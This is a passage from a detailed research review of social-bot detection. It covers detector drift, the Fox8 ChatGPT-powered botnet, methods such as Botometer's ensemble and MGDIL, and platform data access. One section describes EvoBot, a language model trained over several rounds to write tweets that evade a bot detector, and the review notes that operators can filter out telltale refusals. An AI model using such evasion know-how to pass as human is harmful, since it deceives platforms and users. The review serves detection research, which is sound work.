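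By October 2020, 862 of these accounts were still available. The team added 5,332 suspended accounts that had retweeted the same posts as the purchased accounts. They then compared the bots with 27,622 accounts labelled human in earlier datasets.

| Possible sign of a bot | Retweet bots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of posts | 6,153 | 24,560 |
| Posted at least 50 times in one day | 16% of accounts | 42% of accounts |
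| Retweeted within a minute of the original post | 1.25% of retweets | 4% of retweets |
| Share of posts that are retweets | 91% | 34% |

On the first three measures, the humans look more like the usual idea of a bot. Only the share of retweets differs in the expected direction, and a rule based on it would also flag football fans who only retweet their club. Many detectors also treat new accounts and those with few followers as suspicious, but most of the suspended bots had started retweeting more than a year after they were created, and 57% had more followers than accounts they followed.

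The contrast would probably be smaller with ordinary users. The human accounts came from older benchmarks, included celebrities, and averaged 24,560 posts, which is very high for a typical person. The bots also came from only a few vendors, and other vendors may run their accounts differently.

Many of the 862 surviving accounts seem to have belonged to real people before someone hijacked them. Of the 862, 94% were active between March and August 2017, and 33 owners posted that someone had hacked their account. Calling the hijacked accounts bots would be wrong before or after that period. A dataset that stores one label per account can't record this change, and a detector that reads a hijacked account's tweets from a year the label doesn't describe may be marked wrong for a correct answer. In cresci-stock-2018, 664 of the purchased accounts are labeled bot and 133 are labeled human.

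### Why success shortens a detector's life

Most classifiers face some drift as slang changes and new users join. In bot detection, using a detector also changes the bots that remain.

When a platform removes bots, a detector's accuracy can fall even if bot operators change nothing. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 bots post links to known scam sites. The platform removes 90% of these bots and 10% of the others, leaving 80 that post the links and 180 that don't. A rule that looks for these links would have caught 80% of the original bots, but it catches only 31% of the remaining ones. Its precision also falls, because it flags fewer bots but as many humans as before.

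Bot operators change their bots over time. When a platform removes their accounts, they have a reason to make the next ones more like those that survived. A feature that works well in a widely used detector may therefore stop working sooner than a mediocre feature that nobody acts on.

Cresci argues that bot detection breaks two assumptions behind most machine learning: that the environment is stable and that nobody in it is trying to fool the algorithm. Researchers have also mostly reacted to bots they had already noticed, so operators can use a new type of bot freely until someone notices it, collects examples and builds a new detector.

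Cresci proposed testing detectors on different types of bots and on bots from different periods. Most published tests use one type of bot collected at one date. The LOBO test, which leaves out one botnet at a time, tests detectors across bot types. To test them over time, Cresci suggested generating altered versions of current bots to stand in for future ones.

The proposal identifies a real gap, but simulated bots are only guesses about what operators will do. A detector could withstand every variation its makers thought of and still fail against one they hadn't. Real data from different years avoid this guesswork, but the datasets usually differ in bot type as well as year. If a detector trained on fake followers from 2013 fails on political bots from 2023, we can't tell which difference mattered. A cleaner test would be to buy followers from the same seller every year, collect human accounts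 the same way each time, and measure how quickly the first year's detector loses accuracy.

### The Fox8 botnet

Language models made it easy to write varied, fluent posts for thousands of accounts. ChatGPT often refused forbidden requests with a message containing the words "as an AI language model", and a careless operator let some bots post these refusals as tweets. Fox8-23, the most widely used dataset of such bots, exists because of this mistake.

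*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* searched Twitter for this phrase and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts, posted between October 2022 and April 2023. The phrase alone was a poor sign of a bot, since 76 of 100 sampled accounts probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. But several of the others linked to the same three websites, one of them called fox8.news, so the study collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three. These accounts followed one another, used stolen selfies and mostly promoted cryptocurrency.

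Fox8-23 has as many humans as bots, with 285 human accounts drawn from each of four older datasets: gilani-2017, varol-2017, midterm-2018 and botometer-feedback-2019. Their tweets predate ChatGPT by years, so ChatGPT can't have written them. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that the bots and humans tweeted in different periods. The bots also tweeted mostly about cryptocurrency, so a detector trained on Fox8-23 could score well by recognising cryptocurrency talk from 2023. The overlap with older datasets also matters when researchers use Fox8-23 to test whether a detector works on new data. If the training data includes the shared accounts, the detector has already been trained on some of the humans in the test.

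A version of Botometer trained before ChatGPT came out caught almost none of the 1,140 bots at a threshold of 2.5 out of 5. The researchers say that even experts can't easily classify these accounts one at a time.

Programs that recognise machine-written text didn't solve the problem. GPTZero, a commercial tool, gave scores near zero even to the refusals. OpenAI's own classifier did better, with an F1 of 0.84 on Fox8-23 when the team averaged its scores for each account's tweets and chose the threshold that worked best on that dataset. But the same threshold flagged 815 (41%) of 1,986 accounts from a random sample of tweets.

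When the researchers inspected the 250 highest-scoring accounts, only a few looked suspicious. Many had posted only one or two very short tweets, and the classifier gave high scores to phrases such as "thank you" and "amen". If language models ran 1% of the 1,986 accounts, or about 20, at most 2.5% of the flagged accounts were such bots. The team had measured the F1 of 0.84 on a dataset that was half bots, using the same accounts it had used to choose the threshold.

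All the Fox8 bots also seem to belong to one botnet, so a high score on them shows that a detector can recognise one operator's accounts. More careful operators filter out the refusals that revealed these bots.

### Training a bot and a detector against each other

The laboratory study *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what happens when bots adapt. The researchers built EvoBot, a language model that writes tweets for bot accounts in 12 communities from TwiBot-22. They trained it to produce text that a detector would take for human, retrained the detector on the new text, and repeated this for four rounds.

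Averaged over all versions of the detector, F1 fell from 0.770 against the first version of EvoBot to 0.452 against the last. When each version of the detector was tested against the EvoBot from the same round, F1 fell from 0.851 to 0.550, with almost no change in the final round. Retraining therefore helped the detector, but not enough to prevent the decline in F1.

The fall looks more dramatic than it was because the first EvoBot wrote tweets that were unusually easy to recognise. On the real bots in TwiBot-22, the original detector had an F1 of only 0.424, not much higher than its 0.393 against the final EvoBot, so training made EvoBot's tweets about as hard to recognise as those of real bots. The experiment also replaced only the tweets and kept the original bots' profiles and follower networks, which a real operator could change too.

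Accuracy would have hidden the problem. The original detector's accuracy against the final EvoBot was still 0.805, because most of the accounts were human.

Kong's team also tested the detectors on two datasets that neither had trained on. The last column below is calculated from the number of bots and humans in each dataset.

| Test dataset | Accuracy, original detector | Accuracy, retrained detector | Accuracy of calling everyone a bot |
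|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2015 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| TwiBot-20 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

Kong and colleagues describe this as improved generalisation, and it did improve, but neither detector would be useful on these datasets. Four rounds of training against one adapting bot did little to improve the detector's ability to identify other bots.

Evidence from real platforms is scarcer. In July 2026, X said it had removed 42,000 AI chatbot accounts in a crackdown on automated replies (The News International, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*, 2026). This suggests that such bots are now common, but the count doesn't show how many bots X missed or how many of the removed accounts belonged to people.

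### When the platform changes

A feature can also change its meaning while the bots stay the same. The verified badge separated humans from bots well in TwiBot-20, when Twitter reserved it mostly for well-known people and organisations. Since late 2022, people have been able to get one by paying for a subscription. A detector that learned to treat the badge as proof that an account is human would now misclassify any bot whose operator pays for one.

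Enforcement can change bots' behaviour overnight. Among the purchased retweeters that Elmas and colleagues studied, 379 were active on 25 August 2017 and only 17 the next day. Elmas and colleagues suspect that Twitter had restricted the accounts without suspending them, perhaps by demanding a phone number. If a detector were trained on the accounts' recent activity after that date, with the accounts labelled as bots, it could learn to classify inactive accounts as bots, which is the mistake that Gallwitz and Kreil found in Botometer.

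Platforms also decide which kinds of automation to allow. X has launched official chatbot accounts based on its own model, Grok (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). These accounts are bots by the broad definition, but most researchers aren't looking for them, so datasets from before and after the launch may need different labelling rules.

### Accounts that cannot be collected again

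To find out whether a detector has become worse, a researcher needs old accounts as well as new ones, but some types of account disappear faster than others. When Cresci and colleagues checked most of the groups in cresci-2017, 96.5% of the humans still existed, compared with 25.4% of the fake followers. If someone collected these groups again, the fake followers' share of the bots would drop from 36% to 13%. Because fake followers are among the easiest bots to detect, the same detector would probably be less accurate on the re-collected accounts, even if no bot had changed its behavior.

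The surviving accounts also gain followers and post new tweets, so their features no longer match those in the original study. Botometer's scores changed with recent activity even for accounts known to belong to humans.

For suspended accounts, Elmas and colleagues had to rely on an archive that holds about 1% of all tweets. The archive gave them an average of 62 posts per account, enough to see roughly when an account was active but not how much it posted per day or how long it waited between retweets. An account with 100 posts has about a 37% chance of being missing from such a sample.

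The largest loss came in 2023, when Twitter ended free data access for researchers. The Fox8 team warned that year that their study might become impossible to repeat. Botometer had needed to fetch an account's latest tweets whenever someone requested a score. Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media, which made Botometer, replaced it with Botometer X, which is "in archival mode" (*Botometer X Python API*) and provides scores calculated from data collected before June 2023.

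An archived score can still help a historian of the 2020 election, but it is useless for an account created in 2025 and misleading for one hijacked in 2024. According to Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api*, users can also calculate new scores if they supply the data. They still have the problem of getting that data, and the detector may never have been trained on newer bots.

### Getting data in late 2026

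Meta, like Twitter, closed a source of data when it shut down CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for studying posts on its platforms, in 2024. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, calls the result of such closures a "post-API" environment, referring to the programming interfaces (APIs) through which researchers used to download data. OSoMe's *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) also describes growing barriers to data.

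Researchers can instead pay X for data. Since early 2026, X has charged $0.005 per post, with no free tier, according to Archivarix's *X API v2 (official)*, a guide to web archives. At that rate, 200 tweets from each of 1,000 accounts cost $1,000, which many research groups could afford. A collection the size of TwiBot-22, with nearly 100 million tweets, would cost almost $500,000, and searching the full archive requires a more expensive plan.

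The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers another way to get platform data. Article 40 requires very large platforms, those with more than 45 million users in the EU, to give data to researchers who study "systemic risk" there. According to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, researchers can ask a platform for public data or apply through a national regulator for vetted access to data that aren't public.

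The second route matters more for bot detection because public data no longer include suspended accounts. In principle, a vetted researcher could ask for those accounts and the signals that led to their suspension. But the project must concern risks in the EU, so a general benchmark or a study of an American election might not qualify. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) reports from a conference that Article 40 is helpful but "not a perfect solution".

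About 25 platforms now fall under these rules. Reddit joined them in August 2026, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*, and its inclusion could help researchers look beyond Twitter. X is still working on its obligations. *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (Executive Digest, 2026) reported that the European Commission accepted X's plan for transparency and researcher access in July 2026 and gave the company six months, until January 2027, to carry it out.

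### Can outsiders verify the platforms' own checks?

Platforms, unlike outside researchers, can ask an account's user to prove that they are a person. In October 2026, X introduced a liveness check. When its systems flag an account as a possible bot, X asks the user for a selfie video or for confirmation by Face ID or Touch ID, Hutchinson reports. X also plans to let users wave a hand in front of the camera.

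Such a check provides evidence that no benchmark has, but its results would be imperfect labels. Passing shows that a person was present at that moment, but software may do the posting the rest of the time. Someone who doesn't respond may have abandoned the account years ago or may not want to send X a video. Because X checks only accounts it already suspects, the results could show how often its suspicions are right, but not how many bots it misses.

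To verify the check, outsiders would need the outcomes for a random sample of accounts, including some that X didn't suspect, and only X can provide those. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes these documents as long, legalistic and often hard to understand. An auditor with inside access could examine a platform's error rates, but readers would still depend on what the auditor chose to measure.

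In July 2026, Meta launched a badge for users who verify themselves with a selfie, as Smith (2026) describes in *Meta launches new Facebook Verified badge for actual, real humans*. Humans who never apply won't have the badge, so a missing badge is weak evidence that an account is a bot. How strongly a badge indicates a human depends on how hard the check is to fool. In *Meta’s new “Facebook Verified” badge*, written for the campaign group Clean Up the Internet, Babbs and Stewardson (2026) want the British regulator Ofcom to set objective standards for how robust such schemes must be.

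## Which methods improve performance on unseen datasets?

Several methods raise scores on unseen datasets, but the improvement is usually smaller than it appears from the headline figures. One detector reached 79.8% accuracy on TwiBot-20 and 96.4% on Fox8-23 without training on either, but the verified badge and the make-up of the test data may explain part of this accuracy. Some researchers have instead changed the task, building detectors that report the uncertainty of their predictions or look for coordinated groups and campaigns.

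### One classifier for each type of bot

Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues trained a random forest on each of four datasets and tested it on the others. Humans from a new dataset still got low bot scores, but so did many of the bots, so recall fell more than precision. The signs of a bot also depended on its type. In cresci-2017, the most useful feature for identifying traditional spambots was how much their use of adjectives varied, while for fake followers it was the ratio of accounts followed to followers.

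The team therefore built version 4 of Botometer from several random forests:

1. A general forest trains on all the bots and humans, and serves mainly to recognise humans.
2. Six specialised forests each train on one class of bot (simple bots, spammers, fake followers, self-declared bots, political bots and others) and an equal number of humans from all the datasets.
3. Each forest gives a new account a bot score s between 0 and 1. For the general forest, the program uses 1 − s, which is a vote for "human".
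4. The highest number wins, and the winning forest's bot score becomes the account's score after calibration.

Suppose the general forest scores an account at 0.35, which counts as a vote of 0.65 for "human". If the fake-follower forest scores the account at 0.80 and the others score it lower, the account gets 0.80 and the label "fake follower". If the fake-follower forest scores it at only 0.60, the human vote is the highest and the account gets 0.35.

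Taking the highest score helps catch bots that only one forest detects, but it also makes false alarms more likely. If each of six forests gave high scores to 3% of humans, and their errors were independent, about 17% of humans would get at least one high score.

The team compared this ensemble with version 3, which was a single random forest, on six datasets:

| Test data | Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
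|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six datasets | Version 3 | 42% | 52% | 47% |
| Average of six datasets | Ensemble | 84% | 64% | 73% |
| Same accounts combined, without duplicates | Version 3 | 77% | 70% | 73% |
| Same accounts combined, without duplicates | Ensemble | 86% | 70% | 77% |

The gain is far larger in the average across the six datasets than in the combined set. Three of the six consist of Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's politicians and bots, and two of those three contain the same 875 bots, many of which were also in the ensemble's training data. That overlap doesn't explain the whole gain, because the ensemble still beat version 3 after the team removed the shared source from the ensemble's training data. About three quarters of the bots in the combined set come from cresci-stock-2018, and version 3 already caught those fairly well.

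The combined set has 9,432 bots and 8,862 humans, so we can calculate the false positive rate from the scores. The ensemble must have flagged about 39% of the humans as bots, compared with about 35% for version 3. Balanced accuracy rose only from about 0.71 with version 3 to about 0.73 with the ensemble. If 5% of accounts were bots, about one in ten accounts that the ensemble flagged would be a bot.

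Before releasing the public version, the developers added most of the test datasets to its training data, so these tests don't measure that version's performance.

The dataset-of-origin test by Hays and colleagues showed that datasets of the same type of bot are easy to tell apart, so a specialised forest may still learn a separate rule for each source. The ensemble did catch more bots in datasets it had not trained on, which suggests that bots of the same type have something in common across datasets. But the small gain on the combined set is more consistent with separate rules than the doubled average recall is.

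The ensemble has a clearer advantage once a few of the new accounts are labelled. When the developers added accounts from varol-2017 in batches of 50, F1 rose faster for the ensemble than for version 3. Version 3 had more than 67,000 training examples, so 50 new ones hardly affected it. With the ensemble, the developers could train an extra forest on the new accounts and leave the other forests unchanged.

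### Penalising traces of the source dataset

Yang and colleagues trained only on selected datasets, which leaves out data that might mislead a detector. Qiao and colleagues instead kept all the datasets but discouraged the detector from using whatever distinguishes one dataset from another. Their method is called MGDIL (for "multi-granularity summarization and domain-invariant learning"), where each dataset is a "domain".

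Datasets differ even in which fields they record, so the method first turns every account into the same kind of text:

1. A program writes the profile as a list of statements in a fixed order, such as the number of followers and the age of the account. If a dataset lacks a field, the program writes "unknown".
2. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 summarises the account's posts under five headings: themes, sentiment, emotional tone, style and purpose. It must choose from fixed categories.
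3. A much smaller language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reads an instruction, the profile and the summary, and turns them into a vector, which is a list of numbers that represents the account.

Training then adjusts the small model to minimise a combined loss:

L = L_cls + λ_adv · L_adv + λ_con · L_con

L_cls is the classification loss. It is the average of −log p over the training accounts, where p is the probability the detector gives to the correct label, bot or human.

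L_adv is the same kind of average for a second classifier, the discriminator, which predicts an account's dataset from its vector. Training improves these predictions but reverses the signal that reaches the language model, so the language model learns to make the dataset harder to predict. L_adv therefore has a plus sign even though the language model should increase it. If the 13 training datasets were equally large and the vectors held no trace of their source, the discriminator could do no better than chance, and L_adv would be log 13, or about 2.56.

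L_con is a contrastive loss. It compares an account i with an account p of the same class from another dataset:

−log [exp(u_i · u_p / τ) / Σ_a exp(u_i · u_a / τ)]

Here u is an account's vector after a further transformation and scaling to length 1, and the constant τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The sum covers same-class accounts from other datasets and all accounts of the opposite class. Minimising the loss moves the vectors of bots from different datasets closer together and further from those of humans.

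The weights λ_adv and λ_con were both 0.2, and larger values made the results worse. One likely reason is that six of the 13 training datasets contain only bots or only humans. All the accounts in celebrity-2019 are human, for example, so any feature that identifies an account as a bot also shows that it isn't from celebrity-2019. Removing all information about the source dataset would therefore also remove the information that distinguishes bots from humans.

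### Where MGDIL's gain comes from

Qiao and colleagues trained on 13 older datasets and tested on TwiBot-20 and Fox8-23. The table compares the macro-F1 of versions built on the same small language model, and gives the standard deviation over five runs where it is large.

| Version | TwiBot-20 | Fox8-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, with no training for the task | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, profile only | 0.74 | 0.35 ± 0.16 |
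| Ordinary fine-tuning, profile and summary | 0.73 | 0.70 ± 0.17 |
| MGDIL without L_adv and L_con | 0.74 | 0.89 ± 0.03 |
| MGDIL, profile only | 0.77 | 0.87 ± 0.03 |
| MGDIL, profile and summary | 0.77 | 0.94 ± 0.01 |

A random forest scored 0.60 and 0.23 on the same two datasets, so the improvement is large. On TwiBot-20, nearly all of the improvement comes from fine-tuning a language model on text versions of the accounts. Removing both L_adv and L_con lowers accuracy by less than three points and macro-F1 by two to five points on each dataset.

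On Fox8-23, MGDIL without L_adv and L_con scores 19 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning with the profile and summary, although the two should be almost the same. They may classify accounts differently, for instance if one generates the label as text and the other uses a separate classifier. In that case, the classification method would matter more than the penalty on dataset traces. Chance could also explain some of the gap, since the standard deviation is 17 points.

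Qiao's team also fed MGDIL's vectors into five graph networks that otherwise trained only on cresci-2015. The networks' accuracy on TwiBot-20 rose from 56–70% to 79.1–79.6%. MGDIL alone scores 79.8%, so the rise came from the vectors, and the follower network added nothing.

Other methods adapt a detector to the new dataset, typically using unlabelled accounts from it. One such method made results more consistent between runs but did little to improve accuracy. On TwiBot-20, BotRGCN's accuracy rose from 62.7% to 63.3%, while RGT's fell from 69.9% to 67.7%. Another method, AdaBot, has a reported accuracy of 64.4% and a macro-F1 of 74.2%, which can't both be right because macro-F1 can never exceed accuracy.

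### Did MGDIL learn the badge rule?

Hays and colleagues classified TwiBot-20 accounts with 82% accuracy by checking only whether Twitter had verified them. MGDIL's accuracy on the same dataset is 79.8%. The comparison is a little unfair to MGDIL, because Hays and colleagues derived their rule from TwiBot-20's training accounts and MGDIL was not trained on any of them.

But MGDIL could have learned the same rule from celebrity-2019 and verified-2019, two collections of verified humans in its training data. Qiao and colleagues mention verification status as an example of a profile field. The two added losses wouldn't prevent this, because a feature that marks humans in several datasets doesn't identify which dataset an account came from, and L_con rewards features that work across datasets.

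A test with missing data gives a further hint. Qiao's team hid a random share of the profile fields and measured accuracy on TwiBot-20 again:

| Extra profile fields hidden | Accuracy on TwiBot-20 |
|---|---|
| None | 79.8% |
| 5% | 78.3% |
| 10% | 76.7% |
| 20% | 74.1% |
| 40% | 68.7% |
| 60% | 63.7% |

MGDIL's accuracy falls almost linearly, by about 0.3 points for each percent of fields hidden. If it had several interchangeable clues for each account, hiding a few fields should barely lower its accuracy at first. The steady fall is consistent with a detector that depends heavily on one field, but also with one that uses different fields for different accounts.

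There is some evidence against this explanation. The simpler detectors were trained on profile data from the same datasets, and the best decision-tree method reached a macro-F1 of only 0.68. If these detectors also had the badge as a feature, they should have learned such an easy rule. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that MGDIL relied on the badge. Retraining it without that field would show whether it did.

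### Which humans were in the Fox8 test?

MGDIL's training datasets include three of the four older datasets that supplied Fox8-23's human accounts (gilani-2017, midterm-2018 and botometer-feedback-2019). If Qiao and colleagues had used all of Fox8-23, up to 855 of its 1,140 human accounts could have been in the training data.

The team seems to have used only part of the published dataset. Half of the accounts in that dataset are bots, but an accuracy of 96.4% with a macro-F1 of 94.1% is possible only if the smaller class made up about 17% to 21% of the test accounts. Removing the humans from the three shared datasets would leave 1,140 bots and 285 humans, so 20% of the accounts would be human. This explanation fits the scores well, but it is an inference from the arithmetic.

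It would also be good practice, since the only humans left would be ones MGDIL had not trained on. But it would make 96.4% less impressive, because calling every account a bot would then score 80%. MGDIL would have caught about 99% of the bots and wrongly flagged about 15% of the humans. That false positive rate is far too high for a population where bots are rare.

The bots and humans in Fox8-23 may also be unusually easy to tell apart. Qiao and colleagues found that its bots mostly share information and opinions, while its humans more often post about themselves. Bots and humans overlapped more in TwiBot-20. Fox8-23's humans tweeted years before its bots did, so some of the contrast may reflect changes in how people used Twitter.

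The TwiBot-20 scores are also only possible if the larger class made up at least 58% of the test accounts, compared with 56% in the full published dataset. MGDIL's 79.8% and the badge rule's 82% are therefore only roughly comparable.

### Asking a language model directly

A language model with no training for the task can't have learned a benchmark's shortcuts from its training split, so it might seem better suited to new data. In Qiao and colleagues' tests, prompting alone did badly:

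| Model, prompted only | Accuracy, TwiBot-20 | Accuracy, Fox8-23 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 47.5% | 39.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.7% | 51.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.4% | 80.0% |

DeepSeek may have got the highest scores by labelling nearly every account a bot. On TwiBot-20, its accuracy was 57% but its macro-F1 was only 0.39, which together imply that it put nearly every account in one class. That class must be bots, because TwiBot-20 has too few human accounts for labelling them all human to give 57%. Labelling every account a bot would also give DeepSeek's 80% accuracy on Fox8-23, if the test set was as inferred above.

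Qwen's accuracy on TwiBot-20 rose from 55% with prompting to 77% after ordinary fine-tuning on other datasets. The text therefore contained useful information that the prompted model didn't use. Fine-tuning may work partly by teaching the model the researchers' conventions about what counts as a bot.

Qiao's team did not test the strongest models of late 2026. A fair test of those models would need newly collected accounts, because the older benchmarks have circulated for years and the models' training data may include some of the accounts or papers about them. It would also need separate figures for recall and the false positive rate.

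### Detectors that report uncertainty

A detector that can't classify unfamiliar accounts would still be more useful if it indicated when its scores were unreliable. Wu and colleagues designed their detector to do this by examining an account's profile, posts and follower network separately, then estimating how far to trust each source.

A gating network assigns each source an amount of evidence, e. With three sources, the trust in a source is e/S and the uncertainty is 3/S, where S is the total evidence plus 3. If the evidence is 6 for the account's profile, 2 for its posts and 1 for its network, S is 12. The trust values are 0.50, 0.17 and 0.08, and the uncertainty is 0.25. With no evidence, the uncertainty is 1, and the detector uses the estimate it had before processing the account's data.

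Wu's team measured the uncertainty of the final score by its entropy, which is highest when the detector gives bot and human equal chances. A score of 0.60 has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and a score of 0.97 has an entropy of 0.19 bits. They trained the detector on TwiBot-20 and compared the entropy for 100 bots from each of three datasets. Entropy was mostly low for TwiBot-20 and high for the two new datasets, cresci-2015 and MGTAB, as it should be. Each of the three other designs was overconfident or estimated uncertainty poorly on at least one of the new datasets.

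The new detector still ranked accounts from the new datasets little better than guessing, so its uncertainty estimates don't help catch more bots. They are more useful as a warning that some local accounts should be labeled before anyone relies on the scores. The comparison used only bots, so it doesn't show whether unfamiliar human accounts trigger the same warning.

Wu and colleagues also report a better log-likelihood on the new datasets, a measure that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. But a detector can improve its log-likelihood by moving every score closer to 0.5. A more useful test would discard the accounts with the most uncertain scores and check whether accuracy rises on the rest. This may leave few accounts to classify if nearly every score in a new dataset is uncertain.

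### Training against generated bots

Kong and colleagues trained a detector against a language model that learned to evade it. Their final detector averages five classifiers: the original and one from each round of training. F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.56 on the kind of TwiBot-22 accounts used in training. The newest classifier alone reached only 0.46, so keeping the older ones helped.

The gain on unseen datasets was too small to make the detector useful, perhaps because the generated bots differed from the originals only in their tweets. Generated accounts would probably have to differ in how they were collected, as well as in what they post, to help with new datasets.

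### Looking for coordinated groups

Some researchers look for accounts that act together, without using bot or human labels. For example, a program might link two accounts whenever they post the same text within a minute of each other, then search for clusters with many links. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues note that such methods may lose less performance on new data than supervised methods and can find botnets whose members look ordinary individually.

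*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* gives the broadest evidence for this approach. Astroturfing is an organised campaign that pretends to be a spontaneous movement. The study applied one detection method and found very similar patterns across campaigns from several continents and periods. It attributes the similarity to the account operators' incentives. They work for someone else and care little about the cause, so they put little effort into making each account distinctive. Coordination is also hard to hide because a campaign has to spread its messages.

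Finding the same patterns of coordination in many campaigns is a better reason to expect a detector to work on new data than a username or tweet count. But it is mainly evidence of high recall. Genuine users also act together, such as fans who retweet a singer's new post as soon as it appears or activists who agree to post a slogan at noon. Researchers have to apply the same rules to groups like these to estimate the false positive rate.

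Methods that don't use labels can also fail, as Cresci and colleagues' digital DNA method did on the app promoters. Group detection also looks for coordination rather than automation, so it can find paid humans who post from a script and will miss a bot that acts alone.

### Looking for campaigns in a stream of messages

Language models let every account in a campaign word the same message differently, so simple text comparison can miss the campaign. *Lost in Transformation* tests whether classifying messages over time can reveal such campaigns. It finds that even unreliable classifiers can do this if a campaign spreads a lot of artificial content at once.

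Suppose, for example, that a classifier recognises 70% of machine-written messages but also flags 20% of human ones. In a normal hour with 1,000 human messages, it flags about 200, give or take 13. If a campaign adds 100 machine-written messages, the classifier flags about 270 of 1,100. At the normal rate it would flag 220, so the excess of 50 is nearly four times the usual variation. If the campaign adds only ten messages, the excess is about five, which is too small to distinguish from the usual variation.

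The analyst learns that something unusual happened in that hour, but only 70 of the 270 flagged messages belong to the campaign. The method also depends on a stable false positive rate. If people start discussing a topic on which the classifier flags 25% of human messages, it flags 250 of 1,000 human messages, which looks like a campaign.

*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, *PLOS ONE*, November 2026) develops this approach. Grimme used GPT to write artificial messages and mixed them into real streams. Among the detectors, RoBERTa, a small language model trained to classify the messages, did best. The method then combined the detection results by time, user and topic, and recovered clear patterns from the planted campaigns.

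In data from the 2024 US presidential election, the method found growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. Unlike the planted campaigns, the election data had no known answers to check against, so the growth could be real, or the classifier's false positive rate could have changed as the topics changed. Grimme tested the method on messages from GPT, so campaigns that use other models or careful human editing may be harder to find.

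*TeleTwin* (2026) describes a testbed for measuring such errors. It plants campaigns among up to 195 ordinary Telegram channels that discuss a crisis. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it finds 80% of the campaign channels, then count how many ordinary channels on each political side it wrongly flags. A detector that wrongly flags one side more often may have learned to detect political opinions instead of coordination.

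In a second version, simulated channels respond to one another, so a campaign channel's everyday posts change with the discussion around it. Researchers can also measure how often ordinary channels forward the campaign's posts or repeat its message in their own words. This makes the test more realistic than adding finished posts to an old dataset, though researchers still invented the campaigns. If a detector wrongly flags none of the 195 ordinary channels, its actual false positive rate could still be about 1.5%.
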